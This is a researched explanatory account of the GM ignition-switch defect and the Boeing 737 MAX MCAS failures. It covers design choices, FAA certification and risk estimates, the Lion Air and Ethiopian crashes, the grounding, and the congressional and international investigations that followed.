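The fault in GM's switch was simpler than Takata's. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, Saturn Ion and several other small cars, the key turned too easily. GM's specification called for a torque of about 20 newton-centimetres, give or take five, to move it out of the "run" position. Prototypes from the supplier, Delphi, fell well below that, but Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible, approved the switch in 2002. A heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the key to "accessory" while the car was moving, which stopped the engine, cut the power assistance to the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew that cars were stalling but treated this as an inconvenience because drivers could still steer and brake. A Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to the airbags in a 2007 report on a crash that had killed two teenagers. GM had a copy in its files,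 but the engineers investigating the crashes did not use it.

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch with a longer spring and plunger, but GM kept the old part number. This misled the company's investigators, who could see that the airbag failures clustered in cars up to the 2007 model year but found no change to the switch in the parts records. The change came to light through a lawsuit against GM by the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. Mark Hood, an engineer working for the family's lawyer, Lance Cooper, bought a new switch and compared it with the one from her car. The key took more force to turn in the new switch, and the parts inside were different. In April 2013 Cooper questioned DeGiorgio under oath, and DeGiorgio said he knew of no such change. GM settled with the family that September on confidential terms. GM's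 outside expert confirmed Hood's finding, and in February 2014 the company began a recall that grew to about 2.6 million cars.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His report to the board, which became public in June 2014, drew on interviews with more than 200 people and over 41 million documents. It described committees that discussed the problem for years without anyone taking responsibility. Valukas found no evidence that an employee had knowingly traded safety for cost, and no cover-up by senior executives. Critics questioned his independence because his law firm had worked for GM before. Prosecutors took a harsher view of the two years before the recall. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and admitted that it had failed to tell NHTSA about a safety defect and had misled consumers.

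Most of the GM record therefore consists of separate pieces of evidence that nobody combined. Once some employees understood the fault, GM concealed it from the regulator. NHTSA's own fine was $35 million, which was the legal maximum and about two hours of GM's 2014 revenue. GM initially linked 13 deaths to the switch. By June 2015 the count was 111, according to a *Detroit News* report quoted in Care for Crash Victims' *Will Congress Fix Auto Safety?* (2015).

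## The Boeing 737 MAX from design to grounding, 2011 to March 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 dived into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 dived into a field near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading had triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the tailplane to push the nose down without a pilot's command. Most 737 MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had described it to airlines and the FAA had ordered a procedure for dealing with it, but the 737 MAX was still flying with the same software.

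*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the source for much of what is known about Boeing's and the FAA's files. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They set out to assign blame, and Boeing disputes some of their conclusions, but the report quotes the e-mails and test records at length.

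### Larger engines on a low aircraft

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It decided it had no time to design a new aircraft, and instead fitted more efficient engines to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing had built the 737 low so that passengers could board by stairs and ground crews could load bags by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, were only 17 inches above the ground, compared with 28 inches on the 787. The new engines were larger, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher.

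This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft loses lift, or stalls. When a MAX was already flying nose-high, engine thrust tended to push its nose up further. In the wind-up turn, a high-speed test manoeuvre that the FAA requires, the control column should resist smoothly as the pilot pulls it back, but on the MAX the resistance slackened. Boeing's engineers tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. These did not solve the problem, so the engineers chose software.

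The tailplane is the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps on the tailplane's rear edge. An electric motor can also tilt the whole tailplane. Pilots use switches on the column to do this, which is called trimming, to relieve the force on their hands. If a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down. The tailplane is much larger than the elevators, so once it has tilted far enough, pulling back on the column can no longer keep the nose up.

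### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

In the original design, MCAS activated only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were above set limits. Airline passengers almost never experience these conditions. MCAS could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March the two most senior managers on the programme, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at low speed. Because a tailplane has less effect in slower air, the engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A slow stall does not produce a high G-force, so they also removed the requirement for one. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight and did not compare its reading with the other's. After the redesign, one wrong reading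 from that sensor could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took just over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it completely, they had to cut power to the tailplane motor with two switches between the seats, which was the standard procedure for a "runaway" tailplane that moves by itself.

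Boeing had previously put a version of MCAS on the KC-46 tanker, a military aircraft based on its 767. The table compares that version with the one on the MAX as the FAA certified it in 2017, and with the later correction Boeing described in a statement on the Lion Air investigation.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified | 737 MAX after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
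| Activations after one faulty reading | One | Repeated | One |
| Strength | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Limited, so that the pilot can overpower it |
| How the pilot overrides it | Pull back on the column | Cut power to the tailplane motor | Pull back on the column |

Boeing therefore already had a safer design. The staff's report does not establish why the MAX team did not copy it.

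### Ten seconds in the simulator

Engineers grade a possible failure by its worst likely result, and the grade determines how much protection a system needs. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophe, defined as a failure expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The grade for a false MCAS activation depended on how quickly pilots would respond. The FAA assumed in its guidance that a pilot would recognise a runaway tailplane and start the procedure for stopping it within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators that met in 2019, found no studies to support that assumption.

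On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer e-mailed colleagues the results of two simulator runs. In one, the pilot and his colleague worked together and reacted in about four seconds. In the other, the pilot took more than ten seconds to use the cutoff switches and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether to grade the failure as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and rely on pilot training, or to assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing graded it hazardous. A catastrophic grade would have required protection against a single faulty sensor.

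Two runs are too few to measure how common slow pilots are. If one of two pilots is slow, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of slow pilots runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. Rather than test more pilots, Boeing's engineers repeated the result, in nearly the same words, in six versions of an internal document on MCAS between July 2015 and June 2018. At least four authorised representatives, Boeing employees who inspect designs on the FAA's behalf, wrote, reviewed or received these documents. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. The wording stayed the same after the 2016 redesign, even though it let MCAS move the tailplane about four times as far.

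Even the four-second run was easier than a real failure. The simulator reproduced only the tailplane's movement, but a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also triggers false airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shakes the control column. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had never tested how these signals together would affect a crew. Takata's tests of new airbag inflators also failed to match the conditions of use.

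### The plan to call MCAS an addition

Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move from the 737 NG to the MAX with the FAA's Level B training, a short course they could take on a computer. If the FAA had required simulator sessions, the MAX would have cost airlines more. In May 2013 Teal sent senior managers a list of risks to the programme, including the risk that adding MCAS might lead to more training.

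Later that month, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. An entry in the company's tracking database read "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". According to the minutes, if they emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the tailplane. An authorised representative agreed.

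Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had hidden nothing, because its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators and airlines by name and called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed the existence of MCAS. Describing it as part of Speed Trim was technically accurate, but the 2013 minutes show that employees chose that description for reasons unrelated to clarity. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had not treated MCAS as an area of emphasis because Boeing had presented it as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions.

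Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA officials who decided on training. At 11:16 a.m. on 30 March 2016, about three hours after the redesign meeting, he e-mailed one of them asking permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

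By November 2016 Forkner had learned that MCAS now operated at low speed. He told a colleague in instant messages that it was "running rampant" in the simulator, and that he had therefore "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document, the table of differences between the two models. His lawyers said the messages were about a faulty simulator, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. Even on their account, the messages suggest that he had reason, before making the January request, to check what he had told the FAA.

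Forkner and a colleague included MCAS in a training presentation to Southwest Airlines in July 2014, but they described the earlier, weaker version, and the airline's pilots did not receive the information.

### Questions about a faulty sensor

Boeing's engineers raised both of the faults that later combined in the crashes. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked by e-mail whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". On 13 June 2016 a test pilot flying at low speed found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim. The same representative noticed that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate and recommended recording the problem in Boeing's fault-tracking system.

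Two days later an engineer asked colleagues what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. One answered that "MCAS shuts down immediately". That was false, because MCAS could not recognise a wrong reading from the sensor it was using. Another engineer asked whether the trim problem was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is much like what happened in the Lion Air crash.

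At a meeting on 22 June, the participants agreed to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated, so that it would not undo a pilot's trimming at low speed. They decided that the possibility of a false reading did not require a redesign, because other systems would also react to it and the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. They also thought the changes needed no further flight tests. Boeing later explained that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage repeated activations with well-known techniques.

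The engineers' questions look more alarming now than they would have in 2016, when they were among thousands about a new aircraft. Someone at Boeing did ask what would happen if a part failed, but the answers relied on assumptions that Boeing could have checked in an afternoon by running a simulator with a faulty sensor. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that its staff had considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. It added that this reasoning was in an e-mail summarising the June meeting, not in the formal certification documents.

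Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He learned of the ten-second run only when preparing for his interview with the committee. The engineers on the programme reported to the heads of their own departments so, in his words, none of them worked for him, but all of them did. Boeing gave him a bonus in shares after the MAX's first flight in January 2016, partly for helping to keep the programme on schedule.

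### An alert that worked on one aircraft in five

The 737 MAX was supposed to have an alert, AOA Disagree, that would come on if the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differed by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds. It could have warned a crew or a mechanic that a sensor was wrong, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

In 2015 Boeing asked its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, to fix a related display fault. The supplier's fix made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial, which airlines had bought for fewer than 20 per cent of MAX deliveries. Boeing tested and accepted the fix, and did not discover the mistake until August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service.

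Boeing's reviewers decided that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe and postponed the fix until 2020, when a larger model was due. An authorised representative agreed. In October 2017 an employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". Staff drafted a notice to airlines, but Boeing never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working. By November, about 200 MAX aircraft were flying without a working alert.

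Boeing's engineering argument was defensible, since pilots had no procedure that depended on the alert, and an FAA review board later agreed that its absence was not an unsafe condition. But Boeing's customers were relying on a manual that was wrong about the alert. The missing alert is the clearest MAX example of a fault that people at Boeing knew about, judged acceptable and kept from customers and the regulator. The company said that its senior leaders did not know about it until after the Lion Air crash.

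### What reached the FAA

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept two safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but it handed approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and left Boeing to approve the final version. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

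Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had seen it operate during test flights. The international panel confirmed that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of it, but found that the information had gone in fragments to groups that did not talk to each other. Boeing had also failed to update some certification documents after the redesign. FAA staff wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, which examine unusual features of a design, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel thought that a proper review would probably have shown that the tailplane could overpower the elevators.

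The people who approved the training did not know about the redesign, those who saw the test flights did not know about the ten-second run, and Boeing's programme managers did not know about either the run or the single sensor. The committee's staff called this a "culture of concealment", but conceded that it was difficult to know whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate or merely poor judgement. The 2013 minutes are the strongest evidence that Boeing deliberately shaped what it disclosed. The records on the sensor and the reaction time fit at least as well with the explanation that different people held pieces of the information and did not combine them.

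### The flight that landed

Mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor on a three-month-old Lion Air MAX on 28 October 2018. The replacement was a second-hand part that an American repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had wrongly calibrated, so it read about 21 degrees too high. The shop or the mechanics who fitted the sensor could have caught the error with a proper test. The error made the left and right sensors differ by twice the amount needed to trigger the AOA Disagree alert, but the alert did not work on this aircraft.

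That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta. Soon after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake in warning of a stall, and when the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS started to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit reportedly worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the tailplane motor. The captain did so, but the problem returned when he switched the power back on. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed the aircraft with a hand wheel the rest of the way to Jakarta.

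This was a near miss. The crew had found the fault and the remedy, but their written report mentioned neither the shaking column nor the cutoff switches. KNKT, Indonesia's safety investigator, concluded in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the defect remained uncorrected because the crew's report was incomplete. Mechanics worked on other symptoms and released the aircraft to fly the next morning.

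### Lion Air flight 610

The next crew had no third pilot. Flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang on 29 October and hit the sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people aboard, according to the Australian safety bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. For most of that time the captain used his trim switches to undo each nose-down push. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods, and the nose went down further each time. Investigators later found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

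Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, published their preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018) in November, as Annex 13 requires. The final report a year later listed nine contributing factors. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarised them as a chain of events that began with Boeing but would not have ended in a crash without the other failures. Euronews (2019) grouped them as design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance.

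In November 2018 this variety of causes was a reason to treat the crash as unusual. An investigator could point to a badly repaired sensor, an incomplete logbook, and a crew that had not done what the previous night's crew did. The miscalibration was rare, but wrong readings were not, because angle-of-attack sensors were common parts that often failed. A CNN analysis of FAA data found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. A Bloomberg analysis found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds had damaged them.

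### A directive that left out MCAS

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the tailplane push the nose down repeatedly. The next day the FAA made the advice mandatory with an emergency airworthiness directive, the kind of public order it had declined to issue over the DC-10's cargo door in 1972. The directive required crews to follow the runaway-tailplane procedure and leave the tailplane's electric trim off for the rest of the flight. Before switching it off, they could use the trim switches to relieve the force on the column.

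Neither document mentioned MCAS by name. They listed symptoms and a remedy but did not explain why the nose would keep going down or why the movement would stop and start again. On 10 November, after airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent them a message describing MCAS. Pilots' unions in the United States complained that the company had kept the system from them.

Boeing began work on new MCAS software, but on 30 January 2019, three months after the crash, it wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material were still valid. Review boards at Boeing in December 2018 and at the FAA in February 2019 considered the missing AOA Disagree alert, and neither found that it made the aircraft unsafe. In a draft report of 8 February, FAA staff found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the rules. The FAA certified a correction for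 the alert on 25 February, and Boeing delivered one aircraft with the correction before the grounding.

These reviews mostly examined whether Boeing had complied with the rules. The FAA also needed to know how likely another crash was, and its engineers had already estimated that.

### Fifteen more accidents

In the weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers used the agency's standard method for assessing faults in airliners already in service, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. For a fault that is equally likely in every hour of flight, the calculation is essentially

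expected accidents = N × T × U × F × C

Here N is the number of aircraft, T is the years they will fly, U is the hours each flies per year, F is the chance of the fault in any one hour, and C is the chance that the fault, once it occurs, ends in a crash. Multiplying the result by the number of people aboard likely to be killed gives the expected deaths.

The engineers estimated that if Boeing did not change MCAS, there would be about 15 further fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. They assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft, with a working life of 30 to 45 years, and that 99 crews in 100 would handle a false activation correctly.

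If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 45 years, figures chosen for illustration, the fleet would fly about 650 million hours. Fifteen accidents in that time would be about 23 per billion hours, whereas the FAA's usual standard for a catastrophic failure in a new design is no more than one per billion. The estimate also implies one false activation about every 430,000 hours.

The same figures show why the FAA could regard the risk as tolerable for a while. Only about 250 MAX aircraft were in service in November 2018, and Boeing was delivering more each month. If an average of 300 flew for the 19 weeks between the crashes, that was about 110 aircraft-years out of a lifetime total of 216,000. Fifteen accidents spread evenly over that total would give about a 0.8 per cent chance of one in those weeks. The FAA expected new software within months. Grounding the fleet would certainly have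 caused large losses for airlines and major disruption for passengers, while the directive seemed to reduce an already small risk.

The weakest input was C, the chance that a false activation would end in a crash. Only two crews were known to have faced one, on consecutive flights of the same aircraft, and the second had crashed. If C had been 1 per cent, the chance of a crash in two such flights would have been only about 2 per cent. The FAA could reasonably expect crews to do better once they had read the directive, but it had no test showing that 99 in 100 would. If half of all crews failed, the same formula would give 750 accidents over the fleet's life and about a one in three chance of at least one in those 19 weeks.

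In Boeing's 2012 simulator run, one of the two pilots responded too slowly. The FAA did not have this direct evidence of how often pilots would respond in time. Two results were too few to establish the rate, but an analyst who saw them would have found an estimate of 99 in 100 difficult to defend without further tests.

Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, accused Boeing and the FAA of having "gambled with public safety" between the crashes, in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The FAA accepts some risk in every aircraft it allows to fly, and it needed a numerical estimate to compare the MAX's risk with that of other aircraft. A fairer criticism is that the estimated risk far exceeded the agency's usual standard, even with an optimistic guess about pilots. The FAA also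 did not publish the estimate, so airlines, crews and passengers could not use it to decide for themselves whether to keep flying on the MAX.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on the morning of 10 March 2019 in clear weather. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor indicated an impossible angle of about 75 degrees. The control column shook, and once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down.

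The crew cut power to the tailplane motor, as the directive had most strongly advised. But they had not first trimmed the aircraft back to balance, and they had left the engines at take-off power. At high speed, the air pressed so hard on the tailplane that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the power back on to use the electric trim, and MCAS activated for the fourth time and pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

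Critics of the crew have correctly pointed out that the aircraft would have been easier to recover if the pilots had flown slower or trimmed more before cutting power to the stabilizer trim motor. This also shows how much the FAA assumed pilots could do when it made its estimate. They had to identify the fault among several alarms, trim, cut power to the motor and control their speed while flying close to the ground. Of the three crews known to have faced a false activation, two had crashed, and the one that survived had an extra pilot in the cockpit.

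### The grounding

China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the day after the Ethiopian crash, and regulators in Europe and elsewhere followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had found no systemic problems in its review and had no basis for grounding the aircraft. On 13 March it became the last aviation authority to ground them, citing satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site that suggested the two flights were similar.

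The FAA had waited for evidence that the second crash had the same cause as the first, although its own analysis had predicted more crashes from that cause for as long as the old software stayed in service.

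## How the 737 MAX record was reconstructed, 2019 to 2026

By the time the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, investigators knew from the Lion Air recorders that software had pushed the nose down. They did not yet know how Boeing had come to build it that way, or how much the FAA had understood when it approved the design. Over the next 18 months, reporters, whistleblowers, foreign regulators, government auditors and a congressional committee worked out most of this. The court cases, which lasted into late 2026, added less.

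### Reading the recorders

Divers found flight 610's data recorder three days after the crash. The preliminary report by Indonesia's KNKT, published on 28 November 2018, described pilots struggling against an automatic system that kept pushing the nose down. But investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said it was too early to tell whether the system had contributed to the crash, according to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018). His caution was reasonable, because the recorder data could show what the aircraft did but not why its designers had let one sensor move the tailplane.

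KNKT filled part of this gap with tests. In December 2018 its investigators and Boeing ran the simulator session in which the control column became too heavy to move after two activations of MCAS. Boeing had reasoned that pilots could counter MCAS by pulling back on the column alone. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, citing The Seattle Times, reports that both crews took about eight seconds to respond in the real emergencies. This was twice as long as the FAA's guidance assumed.

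KNKT published its final report on 25 October 2019, listing nine contributing factors. Its definition of a contributing factor, reprinted by World of Aviation, covers actions, omissions, events and conditions. Under Annex 13, a contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely, and identifying it does not assign fault. KNKT did not rank the nine factors, and commentators emphasized different ones. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said the report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch it (Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019)). Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, listed the airline's maintenance and the pilots' errors alongside Boeing's design. KNKT's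 chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, went further than the report's list, saying that everything "points back to the manufacturer", The Phnom Penh Post reported.

### Questions sent before the second crash

On 17 March 2019 The Seattle Times published the first detailed public account of how the FAA had approved MCAS. Its aerospace reporter, Dominic Gates, had interviewed current and former engineers at Boeing and the FAA, who described the safety analysis that Boeing had given the agency. The analysis put the limit on MCAS at 0.6 degrees, when the aircraft in service allowed 2.5, and did not consider that MCAS could start again after a pilot had interrupted it. Boeing had still graded a false activation as hazardous, and engineers told Gates that a system with that grade should not have depended on one sensor.

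Gates had put these points to Boeing and the FAA on 6 March, 11 days before publication. Flight 302 crashed on 10 March. Four days were not enough to rewrite the software, and a regulator can hardly ground a fleet over a reporter's questions. But the FAA could have checked for itself by asking Boeing for the current limit and comparing it with the figure in its own files.

The article's weakness was that most of its sources were anonymous and readers could not see the analysis for themselves. Boeing responded that the FAA had considered the final configuration of MCAS. Later inquiries found that only some flight-test staff had done so.

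### What insiders brought forward

Employees who went directly to investigators could tell them which records to ask for. In 2019, Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank filed an internal ethics complaint saying that managers had turned down a synthetic-airspeed system, which estimates airspeed from other measurements and can expose a bad sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later examined that decision and alleged that Boeing had rejected the system partly because pilots would have needed more training (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

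Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, testified to the committee in December 2019. In the summer of 2018 he had urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because tired workers were making mistakes. Pierson suspected that factory defects had played a part in the crashes, but KNKT traced the wrong reading on flight 610 to a repair shop. His testimony is therefore better evidence of how Boeing's managers handled a warning than of what brought the aircraft down.

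The best-known messages, in which Mark Forkner wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, came from Boeing's files. Press reports in October 2019 said Boeing had given these messages to the Justice Department in February, while the MAX was still flying, but had not shown them to the FAA until October. The head of the FAA demanded an explanation. An official who had read the messages in February would have had good reason to ask what had changed in MCAS since 2016, but might not have grounded the fleet.

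Whistleblowers also questioned the effort to fix the process. In December 2020, Senate Commerce Committee staff published an allegation that Boeing employees had coached test pilots before a simulator trial of reaction times that the FAA ran while the MAX was grounded. The FAA called such allegations unsubstantiated. If the account is accurate, the agency wasted a chance to replace its four-second assumption about pilot reaction time with a measurement.

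### Foreign regulators and the inspector general

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review in April 2019 under Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB. Its members came from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign regulators, some of which had accepted the FAA's approval of the MAX without repeating the work. Because they knew how to read certification files, they could see where in the FAA information about MCAS had not been passed on.

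In its report of October 2019 the panel also criticised the rules for derived aircraft. A manufacturer that changes an existing model may keep older standards for parts the change does not affect, which is why the MAX could inherit so much from a 1967 aircraft. The panel recommended that regulators assess the changed aircraft as a whole, including its effect on the pilots, because MCAS had looked like a small addition when examined alone. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. But the panel was reviewing a process and had no mandate to investigate individuals, so it could establish that information had not reached the FAA but not whether anyone had withheld it.

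The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, published a timeline in June 2020. According to his auditors, Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the redesign of MCAS, and the agency's certification engineers did not know about the redesign. Two Republican congressmen, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, drew a milder conclusion from the same timeline, writing that the FAA had followed its process and had relied on assumptions that now needed review (Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020)).

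Both readings can be right, since an agency can follow its process and still approve a dangerous design. The main complaint of Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, was that the MAX was "compliant and not safe" (Levin reported the same remark). In February 2021 the inspector general published a second report on weaknesses in certification and delegation. Congress had already changed the law by then. In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Rick Larsen, the Democrat who chaired the aviation subcommittee, responded to the report by promising to oversee how the FAA applied the new law.

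### The House committee's 600,000 pages

DeFazio's House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure opened its investigation within days of the Ethiopian crash. In 18 months, according to the committee, it held five hearings and wrote 23 oversight letters, 12 of them requests for records. It received 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

The committee's main contribution was Boeing's internal communications from the time, including the 2012 simulator e-mail and the 2013 minutes about how to describe MCAS. Its staff could also look at finances, which a safety board usually leaves aside. Boeing had promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its MAX pilots needed simulator training. Levin reported that this could have cost Boeing $200 million to $400 million. The promise gives a clear commercial reason for the wording of the minutes, although it does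 not prove that any engineer had it in mind.

Other records showed that managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms to keep the programme on schedule. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of Boeing's authorised representatives said they had at times felt undue pressure from management. The survey suggests why representatives who saw the ten-second result might have hesitated to take it outside the company, though it cannot show that pressure changed a particular decision about MCAS.

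WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* described the final report as the most comprehensive account so far, though it contained little new information because much of it had already come out through hearings and the press. The aviation journalist Christine Negroni said that MCAS appeared half a million times in internal e-mails and documents. That figure is hard to take literally, since it would mean nearly one mention for every page the committee received, but her point is fair. Anyone with the right to search Boeing's files would have quickly found the arguments about MCAS, but before the crashes no outsider had both that right and a reason to use it.

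The committee's staff criticised Ali Bahrami, who oversaw safety at the FAA, for knowing too little about the MAX. But they had refused to send him questions before his interview, and an FAA lawyer warned at the start that this would make it hard for him to recall documents and events. Some of his apparent ignorance in the transcript may therefore reflect a lack of preparation.

FAA officials also said they had discussed naming MCAS in the agency's November 2018 directive, as critics said it should have, but decided against it because the system was not in the pilots' manuals. This reasoning is circular, since Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manuals, but there is no sign that the officials meant to hide the system.

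### The Republican objection

Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report. At an early hearing Sam Graves, the senior Republican, had warned against "jumping to conclusions", according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP lawmakers warn against 'jumping to conclusions' on 737 MAX crashes*. Ripon Advance reported that in January 2020 he welcomed the findings of a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary. That committee had concluded that dismantling the certification system could jeopardise safety. When the final report came out, Graves said that Democrats "began by concluding that our system was broken and worked backwards from there". He and Garret Graves called the report partisan, pointed out that no expert review had found the system broken, and wanted Congress to act on the experts' recommendations instead.

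Their criticism of the method was reasonable. Democratic staff chose the extracts, and they studied only a certification that had failed, which Charles Perrow saw as a weakness of accident inquiries generally. The criticism has less force against the documents. The content of the 2013 minutes is the same whoever publishes them, and the international panel, which nobody accused of partisanship, had already found that information about MCAS was scattered across the FAA.

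The two sides also agreed more on remedies than on blame. Twelve days after the report appeared, DeFazio, Larsen and both Graveses announced a joint bill. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it would add duties to disclose safety-critical information, raise civil penalties, strengthen whistleblower protection and provide money for skilled FAA staff.

### Ethiopia against the American and French boards

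Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau investigated the crash of flight 302 with a committee of its own investigators, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes. In its final report of December 2022, the bureau attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, took part in the investigation and accepted the central role of MCAS, but disputed the Ethiopian account of the crew and the sensor.

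| Point in dispute | Ethiopian bureau | American and French boards |
|---|---|---|
| Why the sensor gave a false reading | An electrical fault that went back to the aircraft's manufacture | NTSB: something struck the sensor's vane, most likely a bird |
| The crew | Concentrated on MCAS and on what Boeing had failed to tell pilots | NTSB: the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. BEA: poor coordination between the pilots mattered even before MCAS first activated |
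| Information about MCAS | Boeing had not given crews adequate documentation | NTSB: Boeing had sent it to airlines four months before the crash |

Annex 13 entitles states taking part in an investigation to have their comments attached to the final report if the investigating state does not adopt them. The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian bureau had linked to an outdated version of its comments instead of attaching the current one. Both foreign boards then published their objections themselves.

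All three had some stake in the findings. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, Boeing is American and an American agency had approved its design, and a French company owns half of the business that makes the MAX's engines. The NTSB has the better evidence on the information about MCAS. Levin reported that internal airline documents showed Ethiopian Airlines had explained the system to its pilots before the crash.

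The crew's errors do not settle whether they should have recovered, since the NTSB itself had found that Boeing never tested pilots against all the alarms at once. But when a safety report omits those errors, other airlines lose a chance to learn from them.

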